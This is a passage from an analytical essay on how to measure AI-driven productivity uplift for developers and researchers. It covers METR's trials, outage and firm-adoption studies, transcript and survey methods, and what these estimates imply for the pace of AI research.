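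Changes in people and dates also break the chain. Developers get better at using a given model, and the software they use it through improves, so Told may be shorter in November than in February. Developers may also get slower at working without AI, which would change T0.

Some of these errors are random and partly cancel. If each of five links is accurate to within a factor of 1.2, and the errors are independent, the whole chain is accurate to within a factor of 1.5. Errors in the same direction compound, so five links that are each 10% too high make the product 61% too high. The LessWrong post *we need to get serious about uplift studies*, which proposes comparing each model with its successor, gives a reason to expect upward errors. AI companies train new models on the work engineers currently do, especially work that is easy to check, and researchers tend to choose test tasks for the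 same qualities. The post also points out that engineers stop doing some tasks once a model automates them. Its example is basic web page components, which engineers built by hand until Claude 3.5 Sonnet could build them.

Researchers could use fewer links by comparing models that are further apart. But participants might then be assigned a very old model, and if the gap is wide enough, they may refuse that as well.

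The most serious weakness is that the first link still requires participants to work without AI. If the true uplift in late 2025 was 2, and refusals and withheld tasks lowered the estimate to 1.22, every later estimate multiplied by it is too low by the same factor. Later comparisons between models can't correct this error, but they can track growth from a chosen starting point, which is useful to someone who wants to know how fast uplift is rising and can accept not knowing its level.

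Old records could supply the first link instead. The LessWrong post suggests having engineers use current AI to do tasks that other people were timed on before AI was useful, so nobody has to work without AI now. The results would be expressed in hours of work by an unassisted engineer of 2022. The post estimates that testing each new model on 50 tasks of about an hour each would cost around $10,000. However, the old tasks may have entered the models' training data, and they are less and less like current work. AI can also do many of them alone, which makes those useless for studying what a person and an AI achieve together. The post expects this method to stop working for models released after 2027.

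### Short trials with fixed tasks

Another way to get a first link is to run a new trial with a no-AI condition that is easier to accept, such as the shorter and possibly better-paid experiments METR proposed. METR also considered giving everyone a fixed task to do either with or without AI. In its first trial, developers chose their own tasks, which METR described as the novel part of that trial.

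A developer loses less by working one day without AI than by accepting months in which half her tasks might have to be done without it. Researchers could also enforce the ban, since they can supervise people for a day. Paying sixty people $150 an hour for eight hours would cost $72,000. That is affordable, but METR expects randomized trials to get more expensive as the extra effort of working without AI grows. The study would still miss people who refuse to give up AI for even a day.

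If researchers assign fixed tasks, participants can't withhold any, but the researchers' choice of tasks introduces its own selection. A task for a one-day trial has to be short, self-contained and easy to grade. That excludes the 20-hour jobs that one METR participant avoided, although AI apparently helped most with them. A trial could set such a job and measure how much people finish in a day, but everyone in the no-AI group may score close to zero.

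The participants would also be unfamiliar with the code. METR suspected that AI didn't help developers in its first trial partly because they knew their own projects well. An AI agent can read an unfamiliar project in minutes, while a newcomer might spend most of the day on it. A fixed-task trial may therefore show more uplift than developers get in their own projects, while omitting long tasks lowers the estimate. I would expect these errors to cancel only by luck.

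### Randomizing people instead of tasks

METR also considered assigning each developer to use AI for all of their tasks or none, which makes refusals more likely and an effect harder to detect. The loss of precision can be large, because differences in speed between developers no longer cancel. If AI speeds everyone up by the same factor and each developer does m tasks, then

developers needed, relative to randomizing tasks = 1 + m × (variance between developers / variance between one developer's tasks).

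Both variances are of log completion time, after adjusting for the forecasts. In METR's second trial, m was about 14. If the variance between developers were a quarter of the variance between one developer's tasks, randomizing people would require 4.5 times as many developers, about 257 instead of 57. METR would have to recruit the extra developers while asking each one to risk losing AI altogether.

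The design also doesn't fully solve the problem of withheld tasks. If developers list their tasks before the random draw, they still have a reason to leave out the ones they would hate to do by hand. If they list them afterwards, those with AI will choose different work from those without it, and the two sets of completion times won't be comparable. A better outcome measure would be everything a developer finishes in a month, since it doesn't depend on a task list. It would also work when developers run several agents at once, because nobody has to divide the hours between tasks. But someone would have to judge how much work was done in the month, which is harder than timing tasks.

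### Bans and outages

When a government bans an AI tool or a service breaks down, people lose access whether they like it or not. This lets researchers study people who would never have joined a trial, and nobody can withhold a task in advance.

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on April 1, 2023, and lifted the ban late that month. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compares the public activity of GitHub users in Italy with that of users in Austria, France and Spain, covering more than 36,000 people. Its method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the unaffected countries from the change in Italy, assuming the two changes would have been equal without the ban.

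Experienced users' overall output didn't change systematically, though they completed slightly less routine work, such as debugging. Less experienced users were about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two working days of the ban, and the quality of their output rose. Kreitmeir and Raschky thought these users had been losing time to ChatGPT's mistakes. Models have improved so much since 2023 that the result is weak evidence about current uplift, but the study is still a good test of the method.

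Other analyses of the same ban found different effects. An earlier version of the paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), reported that users affiliated with an organization were about half as likely to release software in the first two working days, then recovered quickly. *Beyond Code* (2025) matched Italian developers to similar ones elsewhere and found that their productivity was 6.4% lower during the ban and returned to its earlier level afterwards. The samples and measures of output differ, and Kreitmeir and Raschky looked at only four working days after the ban, so the results can all be accurate for their own data. None of them is an uplift estimate that one could apply to another setting.

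One obstacle is that the ban didn't stop people from using AI. GitHub Copilot, Claude and Google's Bard remained available, and Italians could reach ChatGPT through a virtual private network, which hides a user's location. If a quarter of the developers had been using ChatGPT for their code and all of them lost it, a 6.4% drop overall would mean a 26% drop among those users. If half of those users got around the ban, the drop among the other half would be 51%. Public records don't show which scenario is closer to the truth.

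Suddenly losing AI access also disrupts work in ways that have little to do with uplift. Suppose a developer finishes ten tasks a day with AI and could finish five by hand, an uplift of 2. During a one-day outage, she does two quick tasks and leaves the other eight until the service returns. Comparing the two days gives an uplift of 5. If she instead spends the outage in meetings she had to attend anyway, the comparison could give almost any number, even though she may have lost nothing. During a longer ban, people can't postpone as much work, but they have more time to find a substitute.

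Workers who lose access to AI during an outage also aren't equivalent to people who have never used it. If they have learned from the AI, like those in the customer-service study described earlier, they keep part of the benefit without it, and comparing days with and without AI would miss that part.

### Losing one model for 19 days

In June 2026, a US export-control directive cut off everyone's access to Fable 5 three days after its release, and access returned on July 1. Hua used the suspension to study 297 developers who had tried Fable 5 in those three days, comparing them with 8,908 developers who used the older Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. Hua could identify the model because Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, can add the model's name to a pull request.

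Fable 5 appeared in 82% of the first group's pull requests before the suspension and in fewer than 1% during it. Access had much less effect on the measured results than on usage. With Fable 5 available, the share of pull requests accepted into a project within seven days was 1.4 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval −1.4 to +4.3). The developers opened 4.8 pull requests a day before Fable 5 came out, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 after access returned.

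These results don't contradict the 1.8-fold speedup in METR's pilot, which used an older comparison model. Acceptance is also a weak measure of productivity. About 93% of these developers' pull requests were already accepted before Fable 5 existed, so there was little room for improvement, and in a sample from the study the authors accepted 95%. The acceptance rate also wouldn't change if developers finished the same work in half the time.

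Hua also studied developers who chose to switch to newer models. Over six upgrades, those who switched had 2.4% more pull requests accepted per week than those who didn't, with an interval from −4.9% to +10.2%. Upgrades that made all of their work 1.8 times as fast should have produced a detectable increase, unless developers used the saved time for something else. Hua attributes the small difference to developers mostly giving agents work that the older model could already do. If so, a link measured on a hard research task should not go into a chain meant to describe ordinary programming.

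The suspension didn't depend on developers' consent, but Hua's main group was still selected for enthusiasm, since it consists of people who tried a new model within three days. It also includes only developers whose pull requests named the model, which about 1% of accepted Claude Code pull requests do. Most importantly, nobody lost access to AI altogether, so the suspension could help estimate the difference between two models, but not the uplift from the first model over no AI.

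### Firms that adopt at different times

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses differences in when companies adopted AI coding tools. Its data cover 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026 and come from Jellyfish, whose software tracks the work of engineering teams. In any month, firms that had not yet adopted a tool show what might have happened to the adopters without it.

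| Change after adoption | Coding assistants | Coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% | +30% |
| Commits (saved changes to the code) | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% | +23% |

All three increases were statistically significant for agents, but only the increase in commits was significant for assistants. The extra code did not clearly lead to more finished work. Chen and Stratton counted the tasks and whole projects that firms completed in their planning software, and found small increases that chance could explain. For agents, they could rule out an increase in output above 12%. Reviewing had become a bottleneck. Reviews took longer and drew more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the code for changes.

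Developers can't bias these estimates by refusing to join a study or withholding tasks, because the data cover whatever they do at work. But firms still choose whether and when to adopt AI, so Chen and Stratton have to assume that early adopters, late adopters and firms that never adopted would have followed similar paths without it. They argue that this is plausible because buying an AI tool involves security checks, legal approval and small trials, and how long these take has little to do with how fast the firm is growing.

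That argument about delays is reasonable, but it doesn't address why a firm starts looking for a tool. Suppose pull requests rise by 35% at firms that adopt agents and by 12% at the others. The estimated effect is about 23 points. If the adopters bought agents because they were starting a large project that would have added 8 points anyway, the true effect is 15. Similar growth in both groups before adoption would be reassuring, but it couldn't rule out a project that began in the same month as adoption.

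The estimates also understate AI's effect on the people who use it. Chen and Stratton measured whether a firm had adopted a tool, and some of its developers may not have used it. If only half used agents and the others' output didn't change, a 23% increase for the firm would be a 46% increase for the users. Firms without agents may also still use AI, since they may already have coding assistants and their developers may use agents through personal accounts.

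Comparing firms with and without AI will get harder as more firms adopt it. The last ones without it may be held back by unusual secrecy rules or old software, which would make them a poor guide to other firms. Studies of individual developers have the same problem when only a few are still willing to work without AI.

### Estimating the missing times from transcripts

A coding agent keeps a transcript of what the user asked for and what the agent did. METR tried to estimate uplift from 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026. It used the transcripts to work out how long tasks took with AI (T1) and had an AI model estimate how long they would have taken without it (T0).

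1. METR divided each day into ten-minute windows and counted those in which the person typed at least one message to Claude Code. A window counted once even if several agents were running.
2. One AI model, GPT-4o, summarized each transcript but kept the changes to the code.
3. Another model, GPT-5, estimated how long an experienced engineer who knew the project would have needed to produce the successful parts by hand. METR told it to ignore failed and abandoned work, and time spent setting up agents.
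4. METR divided the second time by the first.

The results ranged from about 1.5 for one person to about 13 for another. METR regards them as soft upper bounds on the true uplift.

Using transcripts requires no unusual consent, and they would include the 20-hour jobs withheld from METR's trial, which are the kind of work AI helps with most. But transcripts leave out the tasks people do without AI, which are the kind it helps with least. METR gives the example of a researcher who codes with AI for four hours, working four times as fast as she would without it, then spends four hours in meetings. Without AI, the same day's work would have taken 20 hours instead of eight, so her overall uplift is 2.5.

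People also use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped, and estimates based on transcripts count all the hours that work would have taken without AI toward the uplift. One staff member reviewed eight pieces of work and judged that 3.5 of them, which made up 47% of the estimated unaided time, would not have been done without AI.

The guesses about T0 are another source of error. METR compared them with 34 human estimates and found that they were typically within a factor of two or three, and mostly too long. The model tended to count a task as successful if the user left without complaining. Its estimates were also for a generic experienced engineer, while METR's staff usually specialize in what they do and would be faster. The human estimates were guesses too, so even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the times were right.

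T1 can also be too short. If someone spends half an hour reading an agent's code without typing, those 30 minutes don't count. Several staff members estimated their own time savings for a few days, and every estimate was below the figure from the transcripts. Developers in METR's first trial, by contrast, had overestimated their savings.

The person with the highest figure ran more than two main agents at a time on average, while the others averaged between 1.05 and 1.52. METR's trials timed one task at a time, so they may have missed some of the benefit of running several agents at once. With only seven people, though, the pattern could come from one unusual employee.

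The trial and the transcripts cover different people, so their estimates aren't lower and upper bounds on a single number. Even if they were, a range from 1.04 to 13 would be too wide to settle much. METR suggests running a trial and a transcript analysis on the same people, which would show how far the guessed times are from real ones, at least on tasks people are willing to do with or without AI.

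### Asking people after all

Surveys can reach people who refuse trials, provided they answer. METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 129 academics and doctoral students, 87 software engineers and 71 researchers, and their median reported speedup was 3x. Because people may use AI to do more things that matter less, METR also asked in three ways how much more valuable AI had made respondents' work. Those medians were between 1.4x and 2x.

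Respondents answered the three questions about value: how many months they would have needed to deliver last month's value without AI, how many copies of themselves without AI the team would need to replace them, and what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI. The first and third should give nearly the same uplift, since someone who would have produced half the value in a month would have needed two months to produce all of it. The answers differed noticeably, which suggests that people don't have a precise figure in mind and are partly responding to the wording.

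Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part. Other participants came through METR's professional contacts and X, and response rates were much higher among METR's staff and their networks. About 70% of participants were paid, $200 on average, which may have attracted some who had no strong feelings about AI.

With such a low response rate, selection could bias the estimate a lot. Suppose half of all technical workers have an uplift of 3 and the other half 1.2, and everyone reports it correctly. If 3% of the first half respond and 1% of the second, three-quarters of the answers come from people with an uplift of 3. The geometric mean of the answers is 2.4 instead of the true 1.9, and the median is 3. The keenest users of AI stayed away from METR's trial, but they may be more likely than others to answer a survey about AI, or they may be too busy.

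Survey respondents may also misjudge their own speedup. Developers in METR's first trial overestimated theirs by a factor of 1.5 (they estimated 1.25, but the measured value was 0.84). If the survey's respondents overestimate by the same factor, a reported speedup of 3 would mean an actual speedup of 2. But nobody knows whether people who use agents every day in 2026 misjudge their speedup as badly as people who used a code editor's assistant in early 2025.

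METR found some reasons to doubt the reported gains when it checked them. It looked closely at the seven people who answered ten or more to at least two of the questions about value. It could see the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the change. METR's own employees reported lower gains in value than any other group. They may have been more careful because they knew about the earlier trial, or they may have overcorrected. Their work may also suit AI less.

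Changes over time may be more trustworthy than levels. The median respondent put the gain in value at a factor of 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026, and expected 2.5 for March 2027. If people exaggerate by the same factor every year, dividing one year's estimate by another's cancels the exaggeration and shows that the gain grew by a factor of about 1.5 in the first year. However, respondents gave all three answers at once, and someone impressed by this year's tools may remember last year's as worse than they were. METR wants to survey the same people again to compare their forecasts for 2027 with what they report then. It also recommends asking managers, who may judge their employees' gains more realistically than the employees do, though a manager whose whole team uses AI can't observe T0 either.

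## Which uplift does a forecast of AI-accelerated research need?

Forecasting how much AI will speed up AI research requires knowing how much more useful work researchers get done in a day with AI. METR's trials measured only how much faster developers finish particular tasks. The two would differ even if every developer were willing to work without AI, because people change what they work on once AI makes some tasks quicker.

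### Old tasks, new tasks and value

Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, separate three quantities. Uplift on old tasks is the time a person's typical work from before AI takes without AI, divided by the time it takes with AI. Uplift on new tasks is the same ratio for the work they choose once AI is available. Uplift in value compares what a day's work is worth with and without AI, letting the person choose the best tasks in each case. Under certain assumptions,

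uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks.

In an example from a companion METR note, an engineer spends four hours a day on documents and four on pull requests, with or without AI. Each document or pull request takes an hour by hand. AI halves the time for a pull request and doesn't help with documents, so she goes from four documents and four pull requests a day to four documents and eight pull requests.

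- The old tasks took eight hours and now take six, an uplift of 1.33 (a 33% gain).
- The new tasks take eight hours and would have taken 12 by hand, an uplift of 1.5 (a 50% gain).
- If the value of a day's work is the square root of documents times pull requests, it rises from 4 to 5.66, an uplift of 1.41.

The value uplift has to lie between the other two uplifts. With AI, she could finish her old tasks in six hours and spend the remaining two on more of the same, producing 1.33 times her old output. If she chooses something else, it must be worth at least as much. Without AI, she could have done two-thirds of her new day's work in eight hours. She chose four documents and four pull requests instead, so the old day was worth at least two-thirds of the new one, and the value uplift can't exceed 1.5. Economists have used this reasoning since the 1920s to measure how price changes affect the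 cost of living.

The range widens as AI's effect becomes more uneven. If a pull request takes five hours by hand and one hour with AI, the three uplifts are 1.67, 2.24 and 3.

The ordering depends partly on how one measures value. Cunningham and Whitfill assume that doing twice as much of everything is worth twice as much. If doing twice as much were worth only 1.41 times as much, AI would make the engineer's day only 1.19 times as valuable, which is less than the uplift on old tasks. They also define value uplift in terms of the hours she would need to produce the same value by hand as in her day with AI. She would need 11.3 hours instead of eight, which again gives an uplift of 1.41.

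The ordering can also fail if people choose their tasks badly. Suppose the engineer wrongly believes that AI speeds up writing documents, so she writes six and does four pull requests in the remaining two hours. Her uplift is then 1.33 on old tasks, 1.25 on new tasks and 1.22 in value, so uplift on old tasks is the highest instead of the lowest. Such mistakes are realistic, since the developers in METR's first trial misjudged whether AI was helping them. METR mentions other reasons the ordering can fail, such as people spending time on AI now because they hope to get better at using it.

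### What are the withheld tasks worth?

Earlier calculations added withheld tasks back at their full speedup. That is right if developers would have done those tasks without AI, but it overstates the gain if they do them only because AI makes them faster.

In the earlier ten-task example, the developer submits eight two-hour tasks with an uplift of 1.06 and withholds two 20-hour jobs that take two hours each with AI. The uplift on all ten is 2.94 (56 hours by hand against 19.04 with AI). If she would have spent the 56 hours without AI, she does the same tasks either way, so her value uplift is also 2.94.

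Now suppose she would never have done the long jobs by hand. Without AI, she would have spent her 19.04 hours on 9.52 short tasks. Her value uplift then depends on how many short tasks each long job is worth to her, assuming she always has more short tasks of equal value to do:

| Value of each long job, in short tasks | Value uplift |
|---|---|
| 1.06 | 1.06 |
| 3 | 1.47 |
| 5 | 1.89 |
| 10 | 2.94 |

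Her choices rule out values beyond the first and last rows. If a long job were worth less than 1.06 short tasks, she wouldn't spend two hours on it even with AI. If it were worth more than ten, she would have done it by hand. The trial's estimate of 1.06 is therefore her uplift on old tasks, 2.94 is her uplift on new tasks, and the uplift a forecaster needs could be anywhere between them.

Cunningham and Whitfill call a task a "Cadillac task" if someone does it only because AI has made it quick, and it adds much less value than the time saved suggests. One of them began building personal apps when a Claude model became able to produce a working app in one attempt. He had never thought such apps worth the months each would once have taken. Uplift on new tasks can exaggerate the gain from such work without limit. If the developer's two long jobs took 200 hours each by hand instead of 20, but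 each was still worth three short tasks, her uplift on new tasks would be about 22 and her value uplift would still be 1.47.

However, some tasks that people skip without AI are valuable. An Anthropic researcher told METR that researchers there used to skip some experiments because coding a single idea took a day or two. With AI, they now test many more ideas, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Their past choices suggest that such an experiment was worth less than a day or two of their time on average, but it could still be worth several times the hour it might take now.

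A future trial could therefore also ask developers the longest they would spend on each withheld task by hand. If the answer is less than T0, researchers should use it in place of T0. If the developer would spend at most six hours on each long job, her ten tasks would count as 28 hours by hand, and 28/19.04 gives 1.47, as in the table's second row. Her answer would be a guess, but it would stop a 200-hour job that nobody wanted from dominating the estimate.

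The same problem affects estimates for the whole economy. METR discusses a 2025 calculation by Tamkin and McCrory, who found that people used the Claude chatbot for about 11% of work tasks, weighted by wages, and that it cut the time for each by 80%, a fivefold speedup. Multiplying 0.11 by the logarithm of 5 gives a productivity gain of about 17%. METR thinks this is probably too high. Someone whose job includes writing memos may now write mostly the kind of memo that Claude can draft, so the speedup wouldn't apply to all the memos they used to write.

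### From code to researcher uplift

Researcher uplift is value uplift for a researcher's whole job. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes an uplift of 4 as AI help that is worth as much to a company as having its technical staff do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast without AI. Hiring four times as many people would usually help less than this speedup, because they would have to coordinate with one another.

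In July 2026, METR's Thomas Kwa estimated researcher uplift at Anthropic from how much code its staff produce. Anthropic had reported that contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. This figure doesn't depend on anyone agreeing to work without AI.

Kwa first used a standard economic formula, the Cobb-Douglas production function, which multiplies the inputs after raising each to a power. He assumed that researchers spent half of their time coding before AI and that AI helped only with code. Then

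researcher uplift = 8^0.5 = 2.83.

The 0.5 is the share of time spent coding. Kwa described it as roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable. The formula implies that researchers still spend half their time coding, which may be wrong, so he also tried a more general formula.

| How easily code can replace other research work | Speedup in coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
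|---|---|---|---|
| With difficulty (elasticity 0.5) | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| Moderately (elasticity 1) | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| Easily (elasticity 2) | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |

The researcher uplift barely changes because coding time and coding speed must together account for the eightfold increase in code. If researchers have moved their time away from coding, AI must have made coding extremely fast, but if they now code most of the day, the speedup must be much smaller. The effects of time and speed on the uplift nearly cancel when code output rises by a factor of about 7.4, which is close to 8.

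The result depends much more on how valuable the extra code is. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the source of the eightfold figure, says that it almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. When Kwa assumed that AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, the uplift fell to between 2.33 and 2.66. AI may also write more lines to do the same thing. In METR's first trial, ten developers wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's figure by a middle value of 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much code and an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08. Researchers may also write code that adds little to their research, because they enjoy it or because it takes little effort. Kwa's examples from METR include an interactive map of how a project's tasks depend on one another.

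Kwa still thought uplift from coding agents at Anthropic was probably above 2, with a central estimate of about 2.5. His figures exclude any help with other work, and a speedup of 1.3 on that work would raise the 2.83 estimate to 3.22.

Others at METR disagreed, including Nate Rush, who worked on both of its trials. Rush found an uplift of 2 plausible but thought Kwa had inferred too much from one measure. He argued that if AI code is 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is a factor closer to 2.5 than to 8. Under Kwa's first formula, that gives a researcher uplift of 1.58.

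### From researchers to the pace of research

Making researchers faster doesn't speed up research by the same factor, because they also need computing power to test their ideas. Kwa used a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt:

pace of research = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (growth in computing power)^0.45.

With computing power held fixed, a researcher uplift of 2.83 makes research and development 1.77 times as fast. Doubling the pace would require a researcher uplift of about 3.5. The exponent also narrows the gap between Kwa's and Rush's estimates. Kwa's central estimate of 2.5 makes research and development 1.66 times as fast, and the 1.58 from Rush's numbers makes it 1.29 times as fast.

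METR's second trial measured an average uplift of about 1.06, which becomes a pace of 1.03 if it holds for all of a researcher's work. The next table applies the exponent to the earlier scenarios for missing tasks.

| Tasks missing from the trial | Uplift on the missing tasks | Uplift on all tasks | Pace of research |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.06 | 1.03 |
| 8% | 10 | 1.27 | 1.14 |
| 50% | 1.47 | 1.25 | 1.13 |
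| 50% | 10 | 3.26 | 1.92 |

The same trial data therefore fit a forecast in which AI barely matters, with researchers doing a year's work in 11.6 months, and one in which it almost doubles the pace, with the same work taking 6.3 months. Avoidance alone produces this range, without any disagreement about the exponent or future models. The last row is an upper estimate in one respect, because it counts every missing task at its full speedup, including any that developers would never have done by hand.

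If coding is half of research and AI doesn't help with the rest, the range narrows to between 1.02 and 1.38. A forecaster who uses coding trials therefore has to estimate how much AI helps with choosing experiments and interpreting results, which neither METR trial measured.

Kwa says that the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, combines labor and computing power in a similar way. In such a model, an error in researcher uplift carries over to the forecast pace of research, though the exponent shrinks it. The error can then compound, because faster research produces better AI, which raises the uplift again.

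### Assessments of whole companies

Evaluators can skip the earlier links and measure the pace of progress directly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) compared Anthropic's recent progress with its earlier progress, so it didn't need a no-AI group. METR staff spent 11 weeks at the company, held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

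Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa reports that METR would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

METR's main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. That last estimate may be lower because Anthropic's progress before late 2025 was unusually slow, which would make its later speedup look larger than it was.

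METR also subjectively estimated that AI had caused about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026. If so, AI alone had raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration, but it thought other causes had mattered in late 2025. Anthropic's own staff did not agree on AI's share.

Outsiders can't check much of this. METR wrote that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redacted material includes measures of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions and mark where redactions mattered, but readers have to trust METR's account of how the redacted evidence supports those conclusions.

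Anthropic's estimates rose during 2026. In April, the company wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview (the document describing the model's abilities and risks) that AI's contribution was well short of doubling the pace of progress. Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic, in its August risk report, described research as significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, and that the company had become less confident of this because its tests no longer registered improvements. Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the estimate in the late September system card for Opus 5.5 was at least 1.5.

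These estimates matter because Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", which requires roughly a doubling. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

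Staff surveys at Anthropic give much higher numbers, but they measure how productive people feel. In March 2026, the median employee surveyed reported a fourfold gain in output. Redwood Research considered a true fourfold uplift very unlikely. In its review of the February risk report, METR (2026) found that the company's survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its sample size and question framing. By October, staff voting with emoji in informal polls reported an average 12-fold speedup from the best internal model, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

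OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracked several stages of the company's own research, including how much its staff use agents, where researchers spend their time, how many experiments they run and how its models score. Evaluators could use such data to see whether people were producing more code without making faster progress.

### Working backwards from the pace

Some forecasters now infer researcher uplift from the pace of progress instead of taking it from a trial. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) starts from METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

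1. AI models improve because companies use more computing power for training and because researchers find better methods. If training compute grows at its usual rate, methods must improve more than twice as fast for overall progress to double. Cotra's best guess is 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Because METR's estimate is uncertain and AI may not explain all of the acceleration, she continues with 2 to 3.
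2. Finding better methods takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, researcher uplift must be the square of the speedup in methods, or 4 to 9.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace requires an uplift that continues to rise. She therefore suggests that the current uplift may be about 10.

Kwa's figure of 3.5 for doubling the pace of research and Cotra's 4 to 9 differ mainly because they refer to different kinds of progress. Greenblatt's formula describes progress in software. If better methods and more training compute each contribute half of overall progress, speeding up software research by a factor of 1.77 speeds up overall progress by a factor of only 1.39. A forecaster who uses 1.77 for overall capabilities treats the gains from training compute as if AI had sped them up too.

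Cotra's calculation squares the speedup in overall progress, which magnifies any error in it. METR considered speedups of both 1.3 and 3 possible, and these give uplifts of 1.7 and 9. Cotra notes that her estimate of 10 is close to the 12 from the staff polls, but both numbers are so uncertain that they could agree by chance.

The calculation also assumes that computing power for experiments did not grow unusually fast. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes this. He argues that when AI makes researchers faster, Anthropic has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more computing power for their experiments. This experiment compute is separate from the training compute that METR ruled out as an explanation. If researcher uplift and the extra computing power were each a factor of 2, Greenblatt's formula would give a doubling of software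 progress. Without the extra computing power, that doubling would need an uplift of 3.5. AI would account for 55% of the acceleration in the example with extra computing power. Tadepalli's own calculation puts AI's share below half.

The exponent might also change as uplift grows. Researchers who work ten times as fast may spend most of the day waiting for experiments to finish. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that the observed doubling rules out the strongest versions of this bottleneck, since progress sped up without computing power holding it back. He still considers a bottleneck plausible later. If Tadepalli is right that computing power for experiments also grew, the doubling is weaker evidence against bottlenecks than Davidson suggests.

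### How growing avoidance can look like stalled progress

A trial that underestimates uplift could still show how fast it is growing, provided that the error stays the same. On a log scale,

change in measured uplift = change in true uplift + change in the gap,

where the gap is the error from missing people and tasks. If every trial measured 64% of the true uplift, the growth rate would be exactly right. But AI's improvement is itself a reason for people to avoid working without it, so the gap is likely to widen over time.

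Suppose a developer has equal numbers of routine, ordinary and intricate tasks and withholds any task on which AI makes her more than three times as fast.

| | Uplift on routine, ordinary and intricate tasks | Share of tasks submitted | Measured uplift | True uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 2, 1.3, 1 | 100% | 1.38 | 1.38 |
| Year 2 | 5, 1.6, 1.1 | 67% | 1.33 | 2.06 |
| Year 3 | 12, 4, 1.3 | 33% | 1.30 | 3.97 |

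AI gets better at every kind of task every year, and the true uplift almost triples. But the measured uplift falls slightly, because developers submit fewer and fewer of the tasks AI helps most. A forecaster who extrapolates from the measured column will conclude that AI's usefulness to developers has peaked. The only sign in the trial's results that this is wrong is the falling share of tasks submitted.

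METR's two trials may contain a milder version of this error. Measured uplift rose from 0.84 in the first trial to 1.22 for returning developers in the second, a factor of 1.45. If avoidance was negligible in the first trial and lowered the second estimate by 18%, true uplift grew by a factor of 1.77. For the new developers, whose measured uplift was 1.04, one can't separate the effect of avoidance from that of the change in people and projects.

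Other evidence makes a real stall unlikely. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) concluded from METR's tests of public models that the abilities relevant to AI research were growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. Better models may not make people more productive immediately, but a flat trial result is poor evidence that they didn't help if it comes from a period when models were improving rapidly and participants were increasingly avoiding the control condition.

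Trends can also be overstated if researchers measure uplift on whatever people currently do with AI. In the example with documents and pull requests, suppose AI goes from doubling the speed of pull requests to making them five times as fast. Uplift on new tasks doubles, from 1.5 to 3, while value uplift grows only from 1.41 to 2.24. Transcripts of AI use could therefore show rapid acceleration during years when trials show none.

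Avoidance also limits the uplift a trial can measure. If developers withhold every task with an uplift above 3, the average over the remaining tasks can't exceed 3, however good AI becomes. Kwa calculates that AI doubles the pace of research when researcher uplift reaches about 3.5. A trial with these developers could never show that doubling, except through sampling error.
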